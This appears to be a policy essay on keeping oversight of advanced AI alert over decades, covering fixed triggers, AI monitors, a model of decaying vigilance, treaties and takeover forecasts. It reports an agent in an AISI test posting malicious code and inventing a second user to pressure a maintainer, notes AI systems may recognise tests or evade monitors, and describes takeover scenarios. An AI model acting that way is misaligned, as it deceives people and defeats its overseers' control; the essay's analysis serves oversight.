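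American bank regulators were given such a rule after they let many insolvent savings banks stay open in the 1980s, hoping the banks would recover, and the losses grew. The 1991 law makes regulators restrict a bank as its capital falls through fixed levels. They must normally close it within 90 days once its capital drops to 2 per cent of its assets.

The rule worked poorly in the financial crisis that began in 2007. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2011 that every bank that failed after passing through these stages had cost the deposit insurance fund money. Relative to the banks' size, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never triggered the rule. Capital was the wrong thing to measure because it falls only after bad loans have caused losses.

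A rule to call for help when a measurement crosses a fixed limit works only if somebody notices the measurement and is willing to disturb a senior colleague. In a trial of 23 Australian hospitals that Ken Hillman and colleagues published in 2005, some of the hospitals told staff to call an emergency team whenever a patient's pulse, breathing or other signs crossed fixed limits. Staff called the team to only 30 per cent of the patients who crossed the limits and later went into intensive care. The hospitals with the teams did not have significantly fewer deaths, cardiac arrests and unplanned admissions to intensive care than the others.

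Company frameworks contain triggers of this kind, but the companies can change them, as Anthropic did with its weapons threshold. Legal triggers are firmer and are based on how much computation a developer used in training. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and it imposes extra duties whether or not anyone is worried about the model. New York's threshold is 10²⁶. These triggers lead to assessments and reports, but none of them stops a model. CSIS observes that the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York omit a requirement to be able to shut models down, which was in a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024.

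The FRONTIER Act would partly help keep oversight alert. A verifier who found an imminent risk of catastrophe would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary could do nothing. An order restricting a model would lapse after 45 days if provisional and 90 if final, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding of danger. Expiry dates protect companies from careless or political orders, but they also end the restriction if officials lose interest. Barkett and colleagues prefer the opposite default for releases, in which a model reaches more users only when there is positive evidence that the last stage was safe.

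The thresholds that trigger oversight also become outdated. Developers keep learning to get the same ability from less computation, so a dangerous model could one day fall below the threshold. The sponsors' summary of the FRONTIER Act describes a power for an official to raise the bill's thresholds, but none to lower them. A fixed threshold also gives people a reason to stay just under it, as happened with the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

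### AI systems as monitors

An AI monitor does not get bored, and it can read far more than any team of people. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, software sorted mammograms by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. These radiologists found 29 per cent more cancers than those working in the usual way, with 44 per cent less reading. Sorting may also make rare targets easier to catch. If software passes on only the most suspicious cases, a larger share of what people see is real, which gives them more reason to look carefully, although they will never see what the software wrongly discards.

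Unlike a tumour, an AI agent working against its developers might try to evade the software that monitors it. It could also share weaknesses with the model monitoring it, since companies train models on similar data by similar methods. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models and found that on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. A second monitor adds little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the first.

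People may also rely too much on a monitor, as in the experiments on automation complacency, and lose the skill to do without it. A 2025 study examined 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using AI in some of their colonoscopies. In the colonoscopies they did without AI, the share in which they found a growth that might become cancerous fell from 28 per cent before the change to 22 per cent after it. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the clinics may have contributed to the fall.

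Companies can limit these problems. A monitor from a different developer, or an older and weaker model that people have more reason to trust, is less likely to fail in the same way as the model it watches. Staff can read a random sample of what the monitor passed as harmless, which keeps them in practice and shows what it misses. Planted tests work on AI monitors too, and a company can run thousands of them without tiring anyone. AI companies already use models to search their records, and they have little choice given the current volume of records. But people can easily come to trust a monitor that rarely raises an alarm and stop checking it, so somebody has to keep testing it even in years when it finds nothing.

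### The evidence compared

The arrangements below are ranked by how good the evidence is, not by how much they matter. Laws rank low because nobody can run a trial of them, but several of the other arrangements would be hard to maintain without a law.

| Rank | Arrangement | Decay it counters | Best evidence | AI in December 2026 | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Several overseers, which the firm neither chooses nor pays | Capture, budget cuts | Randomised trial of pollution auditors; comparison of bank examiners | Several overseers, nearly all reliant on developers for access | Each relies on the others |
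| 2 | Drills and planted tests | Complacency | Laboratory experiments and airport tests; good for measuring, mixed for improving | A few research exercises | Staff learn when tests are coming |
| 3 | AI monitors | Human fatigue | Large medical trial; little on AI that tries to hide | In wide use inside companies | Shared blind spots, lost skills |
| 4 | Incident reports and an investigation board | Structural secrecy | Long aviation record, without a comparison group | Reporting laws with narrow definitions; no board | People stop seeing events as incidents |
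| 5 | Triggers fixed in advance | Fading attention, normalization of deviance | Hospital trial and banking record, both disappointing | Company thresholds and legal limits on computation | Wrong measurement, ignored or outdated limits |
| 6 | Whistleblower protection | Suppressed warnings | Study of corporate fraud | California, Illinois and the EU; no federal law specific to AI | Nobody acts on the warning |
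| 7 | Independent safety staff | Production pressure | The Navy's submarine record | Limited powers at some companies | Checks become paperwork |
| 8 | Lasting legal duties | Fading attention, changes of government | Histories of individual laws | In force in the EU and California; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 | Amendment, delay or federal override |
| 9 | Industry fees | Budget cuts | History of the nuclear regulator, mixed | Not used for AISI or CAISSI | Dependence on the industry's size and goodwill |

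## Can a strategy that needs lasting vigilance succeed?

Even an overseer with legal backing, protected funding and regular drills will probably become less alert between alarms. How much this matters depends on how fast vigilance decays, how often something renews it and how long the danger lasts. A simple model can only illustrate how these factors combine, because nobody has measured them.

### An illustrative model

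Suppose that without oversight the chance of an AI catastrophe would be h per year, and that vigilance removes a share v of it. The hazard rate, which is the chance per year that the disaster happens given that it has not happened yet, is then

h(1 − v).

If h is 1 per cent and v is 0.95, the hazard rate is 0.05 per cent a year.

Now let vigilance decay. After an alarming event, v returns to its highest value, v0. It then shrinks at a steady rate d, so that t years later it is v0 × e^(−dt), where e is about 2.718. If the next alarming event comes T years after the last one, the average of v over the interval is

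v0(1 − e^(−dT)) / (dT).

The chance of a catastrophe within N years is 1 − e^(−hN(1 − average v)).

In this example, h = 1 per cent, v0 = 0.95 and d = 0.1, which halves vigilance about every seven years. With an alarm every five years, dT is 0.5 and e^(−0.5) is 0.6065, so the average v is 0.95 × 0.3935 / 0.5, or about 0.75. That leaves a quarter of the original danger, or 0.25 per cent a year. Over 60 years this adds up to about 0.15, so the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−0.15), or about 14 per cent. The other rows are calculated the same way.

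| Case | Average v | Hazard rate per year | Risk over 60 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vigilance never decays | 0.95 | 0.05% | 3% |
| Alarm every 5 years | 0.75 | 0.25% | 14% |
| Alarm every 20 years | 0.41 | 0.59% | 30% |
| No oversight at all | 0 | 1% | 45% |

If alarms come 20 years apart, v falls to 0.13 before the next one, and oversight that at first removes 95 per cent of the danger cuts the 60-year risk by only a third. Irregular alarms are worse than regular ones. If they came at random, once every five years on average, the risk would be about 19 per cent instead of 14, because vigilance would decay a long way in the longest gaps.

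Good oversight prevents many of the events that would renew it. In the model, an excellent overseer with a v0 of 0.95 and an alarm every 20 years faces a 30 per cent risk over 60 years, while a mediocre one with a v0 of only 0.80, whose lapses cause an alarm every five years, faces 20 per cent. This is not a reason to want more accidents, since the model ignores the harm that real alarms often do to people.

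The model allows two ways out of the trap. One is to renew vigilance without waiting for an accident. A yearly drill that worked as well as a real alarm would cut the 60-year risk to about 6 per cent, though research on fake phishing emails suggests that most drills work much less well. The other is to stop vigilance from decaying to zero. If laws and secure budgets meant that v decayed towards 0.5 instead, the risk with an alarm every 20 years would be 17 per cent rather than 30. Downs's finding that agencies usually survive the loss of public interest suggests that such a floor exists, but nobody knows how high it is.

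### When the danger itself rises or falls

Sixty years is short compared with the centuries Weinberg had in mind. If the hazard rate is a constant λ above zero, the chance of getting through t years without disaster is e^(−λt), which shrinks towards zero over time, so disaster is eventually certain. Even in the best row of the table, where vigilance never decays, the risk reaches 39 per cent after 1,000 years and 92 per cent after 5,000.

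The result changes if the underlying hazard falls over time. Suppose it starts at h and declines exponentially at rate k, so that after t years it is h × e^(−kt). The total hazard over all future time is then finite, h/k, and the chance that the catastrophe never happens is e^(−h/k). With h = 1 per cent and k = 0.05, which halves the hazard about every 14 years, the total is 0.2, and the chance that the catastrophe ever happens is 18 per cent without oversight. Oversight that halved the hazard throughout would reduce this to about 10 per cent.

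If the underlying danger, h, grew by about 5 per cent a year, the 60-year risk would be 17 per cent instead of 3, even if the overseer kept removing 95 per cent of the danger. In the long run, then, whether the danger is shrinking matters more than whether overseers are performing at their best.

Several things could make h fall. Researchers might find a reliable way to make models do what people intend. Software companies could fix the flaws that AI-assisted criminals exploit, and firms that sell synthetic DNA could check every order for dangerous sequences. Progress in AI might also level off, which would give defenders time to catch up. But h could also rise, because models are becoming more capable, people are giving them more to do, and better algorithms and cheaper hardware let more developers build a model of any given ability.

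Economists have asked which way the balance tends to go. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) starts from a claim common among people who study human extinction, that technological progress has raised the risk so far and that we are living through a "time of perils" that will end either in lasting safety or in the loss of civilisation. Aschenbrenner had argued earlier that people have more reason to spend money on staying alive as they become richer. This spending would eventually lower h if it went towards the right dangers. The evidence on disaster relief and pandemic budgets gives reason to doubt that the money will go there in time.

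### The case for muddling through

Governments seldom try to remove a danger for good, and the political scientist Charles Lindblom thought they were usually right not to. His 1959 article *The Science of "Muddling Through"* compared two ways of making policy. In the "root" method, officials settle their goals, list the options and predict the consequences of each. In the "branch" method, or muddling through, they compare a few options that differ only slightly from current policy, choose one and return to the problem later. Lindblom thought nobody had enough time or knowledge to use the root method on a complicated problem.

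He wrote that policy is "made and re-made endlessly", in a passage reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD should control R&D programs incrementally, not through lifecycle controls predicted up-front* (2020). The passage gives four ways in which small steps help officials avoid serious, lasting mistakes. Earlier steps show what similar steps are likely to do, and each new step tests the predictions behind the last one. Officials do not need to make big jumps that require predictions beyond anyone's knowledge, and they can often correct an error fairly quickly.

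The obvious objection is that people who look only at small changes will overlook something important. *Assessing incrementalism* recounts Lindblom's reply that every important value or interest has a watchdog. Another agency or a pressure group will defend what one agency neglects, and the bargaining between them may take account of more than any single planner could. Lindblom later weakened this reply in *Politics and Markets* (1977) by arguing that business has a privileged position in politics that other groups cannot match.

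Bendor (2015), in *Incrementalism*, found that Lindblom's "muddling through" no longer exists as a distinct approach to policymaking, but that its main components are flourishing in fields such as computer science. Those components are to search close to what already works, to adapt repeatedly and to draw on many minds. AI companies do all of this when they release a model to a few users, watch what happens and adjust the safeguards.

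Lindblom's fourth advantage, however, disappears with catastrophic risk, because nobody can correct an error that has killed most people or put them permanently under an AI system's control. The first is also doubtful. The Israeli political scientist Yehezkel Dror objected in 1964 that officials learn from small steps only while the problem and the means of dealing with it stay much the same. AI changes within months. *Muddling Through*, a set of University of Utah teaching notes, lists neglect of important possible outcomes as a feature of the branch method, and a catastrophe that has never happened is easy to neglect.

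Muddling through can also turn into drift. NASA's engineers did something close to what Lindblom recommended when they compared each damaged O-ring with earlier damage, and they stopped judging the damage by the original standard. Small steps are safer if somebody also checks how far they have moved in total from the starting point, as Dutch engineers do when they measure each dike against a legal standard.

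### The case for resilience

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor want institutions that can cope with harm as well as prevent it. They borrow a definition of resilience as a system's capacity to withstand a shock and keep its essential functions. This means limiting the damage when something goes wrong, and making it less likely that a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model, does any damage.

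Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups. The first protects things that AI may weaken, such as a free press. The second builds up expertise in government and research on risks. The third includes early-warning systems, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. They think people who disagree about AI could support all three of these groups. The fourth, which includes openly released models and competition between regulators, would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend cautiously pursuing these measures too, while staying ready to change course.

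They mainly argue against nonproliferation, the attempt to limit who can build powerful AI. The necessary knowledge is already widespread and costs keep falling, so they expect enforcement to need ever harsher measures. They also think nonproliferation makes society brittle, because a world that relied on guarding a few developers would have little protection if someone stole a model or a safety technique failed.

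In the model, resilience lowers h and makes survival depend less on v. A hospital with secure computers is safer even in a year when the AI regulator has lost interest. But resilience needs upkeep too, as the depleted American stockpile of masks showed in 2020.

Narayanan and Kapoor would probably object to the model's numbers. They think estimates of AI risk are personal judgements, because there are no comparable past events to count and no precise theory to calculate from. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system does enormous harm by acting against its developers' intentions, a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and research could show this. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements ruled out a collision. Their argument is a good reason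 to distrust any particular value of h, but decay still raises the risk whenever h is above zero, and overseers would have to stay alert while the research went on.

Narayanan and Kapoor also expect a dangerous system to reveal itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. Events in 2026 partly support this. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, describes a test by Britain's AISI in which an agent running on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub, a website where programmers share software. When the code's maintainer resisted, the agent invented a second user to argue that its request was reasonable. The test revealed this behaviour, but Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports a warning from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano that AI systems can recognise tests and change their behaviour in response. A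 system that behaved well only when tested would pass every minor trial. Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem and point out that defenders can examine a model's internal workings. If so, somebody has to keep solving that problem as models improve, which is itself a form of vigilance.

### The case for leaving the dangerous period

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that leads to a different strategy. As the EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, a state risk comes from being in a certain situation, so it grows with the time spent there. For example, an asteroid is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The best plan is usually to get out of such a situation soon. A step risk comes from moving into a new situation, and the total risk does not generally depend on how long the move takes. The entry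 suggests AI as perhaps the clearest example. It may be better to go through a step risk quickly or slowly, depending on the case.

According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the book, Bostrom judged the state risks of the world before advanced AI to be low compared with the risk of the step to it, which was a reason not to hurry. His position has since shifted. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes a working paper making a case for cautious acceleration, based largely on the interests of people alive today, many of whom will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure. His slogan, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means moving quickly towards superintelligence and slowing down just before the end.

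If AI is a step risk, a steady yearly hazard is the wrong way to model it, and overseers need to be at their best only during the step. But criminals can misuse capable models for as long as those models exist, which is a state risk. Even the danger of a takeover may be spread over many steps, if each new generation of models brings its own chance of disaster. Twenty generations with a 1 per cent risk each would carry a total risk of about 18 per cent. Overseers would then have to stay vigilant through every generation, much as they would for a state risk.

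Toby Ord, another philosopher, described the goal of existential security in *The Precipice* (2020). *what is existential security*, a forum post made up mostly of quotations from the book, gives his definition of it as a place where the risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential "is low and stays low". Ord wants humanity first to get out of immediate danger and then to build lasting safeguards. He compares the total risk over humanity's future to a budget that nobody can refill, so each generation has to use as little of it as possible.

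His numerical example uses the same mathematics as the falling hazard above. A risk held at 1 per cent per century would give humanity another 100 centuries on average, about 5 per cent of the time it has already survived. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent and so on, the risks for all future centuries would add up to 0.01 / 0.1 = 0.1. Humanity would then have a better than 90 per cent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe.

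Ord does not think this would require ever greater effort. Understanding a risk, or building an institution to manage it, also helps in later centuries, and the number of dangerous technologies to invent may be limited. The post adds that a constant risk would also be acceptable if small enough. A risk of one in 100 trillion per year would add up to about 1 per cent over a trillion years.

No human institution could plausibly keep a risk that low by watching carefully. Ord's argument therefore favours using vigilance to gain time while people reduce the danger itself, and counts against relying on vigilance for ever. It is less useful for judging a plan for the next 60 years, when decay matters more than the distant future does.

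### Institutions that do not forget

Vigilance might also stop decaying. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that if AI could do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, people could build institutions that pursued a chosen goal faithfully for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. One of the paper's examples is enforcing a ban on weapons of mass destruction.

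States have been unstable so far because foreign powers invade them, leaders die and their successors want something else, new technologies change what people value, and soldiers or officials rebel. Hitler's Reich, for example, lasted only 12 years. An institution staffed by AI systems would have no succession problem and no human staff to rebel, and if it dominated the world it would have no serious rivals.

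The same systems could resist the slower kinds of decay. An institution could store an entire AI mind that understood the institution's purpose, rather than a written charter whose meaning people later forget, and keep copies in many places. For an important decision, it could start a fresh copy with the original values, give that copy only the information it needed, and compare its answer with those of systems that had been working for years. The institution could also take a majority vote among several systems. If three systems each make a mistake 1 per cent of the time, independently, two or more will be wrong together only about 0.03 per cent of the time. This calculation assumes independence, but today's models tend to make the same mistakes.

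In the model's terms, such an institution would have a d close to zero. Finnveden and his co-authors are fairly confident that it could preserve information and defend itself. They are less sure that anyone could give AI systems the intended goals, or keep those goals from shifting as the systems learned, though they suspect both are possible with enough time and effort. This makes the idea a poor answer to the present problem. People need vigilance partly because they cannot yet make AI reliably do what they intend, and they could not safely delegate that vigilance to AI systems until they had solved this.

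Staying loyal also conflicts with staying alert. The paper suggests that a very conservative institution could prevent drift by keeping its AI systems away from any experience that might change their values and, in the extreme case, by halting progress in philosophy and technology. But a vigilant institution has to notice new kinds of danger, which might require revising old assumptions. An institution that never revised them could guard perfectly against the threats its founders knew about but miss new ones.

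The greater danger is that the founders themselves might be wrong or cruel. Finnveden and his co-authors point out that fixing bad values in place for millions of years could itself be an existential catastrophe. A dominant institution might protect itself by watching everyone closely enough to stop them from building a rival or leaving its territory, and a dictator could use the same methods. Finnveden and his co-authors think it may be good for some institutions to allow change only through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes. They also note that an institution could become stable gradually, first for decades and then for centuries, which would give people time to find mistakes. But this gradual process could also leave a government with a permanent arrangement that nobody had openly chosen.

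### Exits also need guards

The difficulty of staying vigilant for decades is a reason to end the dangerous period as soon as possible, but most of the proposed ways to end it also need somebody to keep watch for a long time.

The most detailed proposal for a halt is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned of human extinction from AI. Under its draft treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban anyone from training a model using more than 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 leading AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside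 a monitored facility.

The coalition would have to find existing chips, track new ones from the factory and give inspectors continuing physical access to data centres. It would also have to restrict research, because better algorithms make AI more capable with the same amount of computation. Inspectors would use interviews and whistleblowers to check compliance with the research restrictions. Scher and colleagues expect the halt to last "potentially decades", and accept that advances in AI could make it less effective. They think a pause by the United States alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

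Vigilance would decay under this treaty much as it does at AISI or in a company's safety team. Inspectors would rarely find anything. Every year, governments would give up the benefits of better AI to prevent a disaster that most of their citizens had never seen. If the treaty succeeded, it would also remove the new products and incidents that have kept AI in the news since 2022.

Somebody would also have to decide when to end a treaty limiting AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines earlier agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None of them has conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit terms mostly cover a country that wants to leave early. Finke expects AI companies to work hard to meet any condition for relaxing the limits, whether or not they fulfil its purpose,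 while others might try to keep the treaty going after AI has become safe. A fixed end date would be easy to verify, but developers could spend the last years preparing for a race, and everyone with a stake in the decision would know when to start lobbying.

He recommends a fixed period during which a new organisation works out what would make development safe, with a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances at four months' notice. He chose four months because that is roughly how long the fastest company has taken to build a frontier data centre. Capture would be a danger here too, because the treaty's safety would depend on how well the new organisation resisted pressure from companies and governments.

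Older treaties show how much monitoring matters. The 1972 convention against biological weapons had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme after signing. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, has done far better. Countries had agreed to stop making the gas CFC-11 by 2010, but in 2018 scientists reported that emissions were rising again. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and within about a year emissions had fallen sharply. The treaty held because researchers were still measuring the air three decades after it was signed.

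Some exits leave much less to guard, so this reply does not show that exits are pointless. After the World Health Organization declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries stopped vaccinating against it, and officially only two laboratories still hold the virus. Some danger remains. In 2014 a worker in Maryland found forgotten vials of the virus in a storage room. But watching two laboratories is much easier than vaccinating the world. A halt to AI would leave more to guard than smallpox eradication did, because millions of chips would still exist and thousands of people would still know how to train a model.

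Shortening the period of danger also reduces the total risk, even if vigilance does not improve. If vigilance averaged 0.41, as in the model with an alarm every 20 years, the risk would be about 11 per cent over 20 years of danger, compared with 30 per cent over 60 years. A treaty whose inspectors grew careless would therefore still be worth a good deal if it allowed researchers to make AI safe within 20 years, but not if it only postponed the problem.

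### If the decisive years are the next few

All this assumes that we have decades, which Paul Christiano doubts. He helped invent the method of training AI from people's ratings and led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. He now heads the non-profit Alignment Research Center and recently joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes the opening claim of his Hinton Lectures, given in Toronto in November 2026, that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Christiano put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

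He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would be in charge, and that people would be as unable to stop them as an ordinary person is to stop the American military. He thought much of the risk lay beyond the first year, but saw meaningful risk in the next six to 12 months. In an interview the following week (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent. He also doubted that risk assessment and governance were mature enough for people to notice when things started to go wrong and respond properly.

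The model shows why decay matters less on this timescale. If the coin flip is the three-year risk without useful oversight, and vigilance now removes only 30 per cent of it, then with d at 0.1 as before, the risk over three years is about 40 per cent. Stopping the decay completely would lower that only to 38 per cent, whereas starting with vigilance at 0.95 and letting it decay would lower it to 12 per cent. An institution that expects its hardest test in 2028 should therefore worry less about its budget in 2045 than about whether it can already detect a dangerous model and get somebody to stop it.

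Such readiness includes knowing who would act and how. Christiano warned that an AI system resisting control could recruit human allies and spread confusion, so that people would not know whether AI, a government or a technology company was causing the trouble. A government that tried to shut the system down might look like the aggressor. Officials would have to decide in advance what evidence to trust and who had the authority to order a shutdown, but at the end of 2026 the American testing centre had no permanent director.

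Decay still matters over short timescales, though. Some of the safety institutes and company frameworks weakened within three years, which suggests that decay can be much faster than the model assumes. Christiano also wants the laboratories to pause work on improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, quotes him as saying, "I think they should stop that right now". If they did, and governments made sure that everyone complied, the decisive few years could become many, and the overseers would again have to stay alert through a long period in which nothing seemed to happen.

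Christiano's forecast may also prove wrong, or people may be lucky. Three years without a takeover would be weak evidence against him. He would have given that outcome a 50 per cent chance at full speed, and a sceptic who had put the risk at 1 per cent would have given it 99 per cent, so surviving until late 2029 would favour the sceptic by only about two to one. The public would probably see it as much stronger evidence that he was wrong, as many people did with warnings about the millennium bug when computers kept working on 1 January 2000. Overseers asking for money in 2030 would then have to explain why the danger had not passed.
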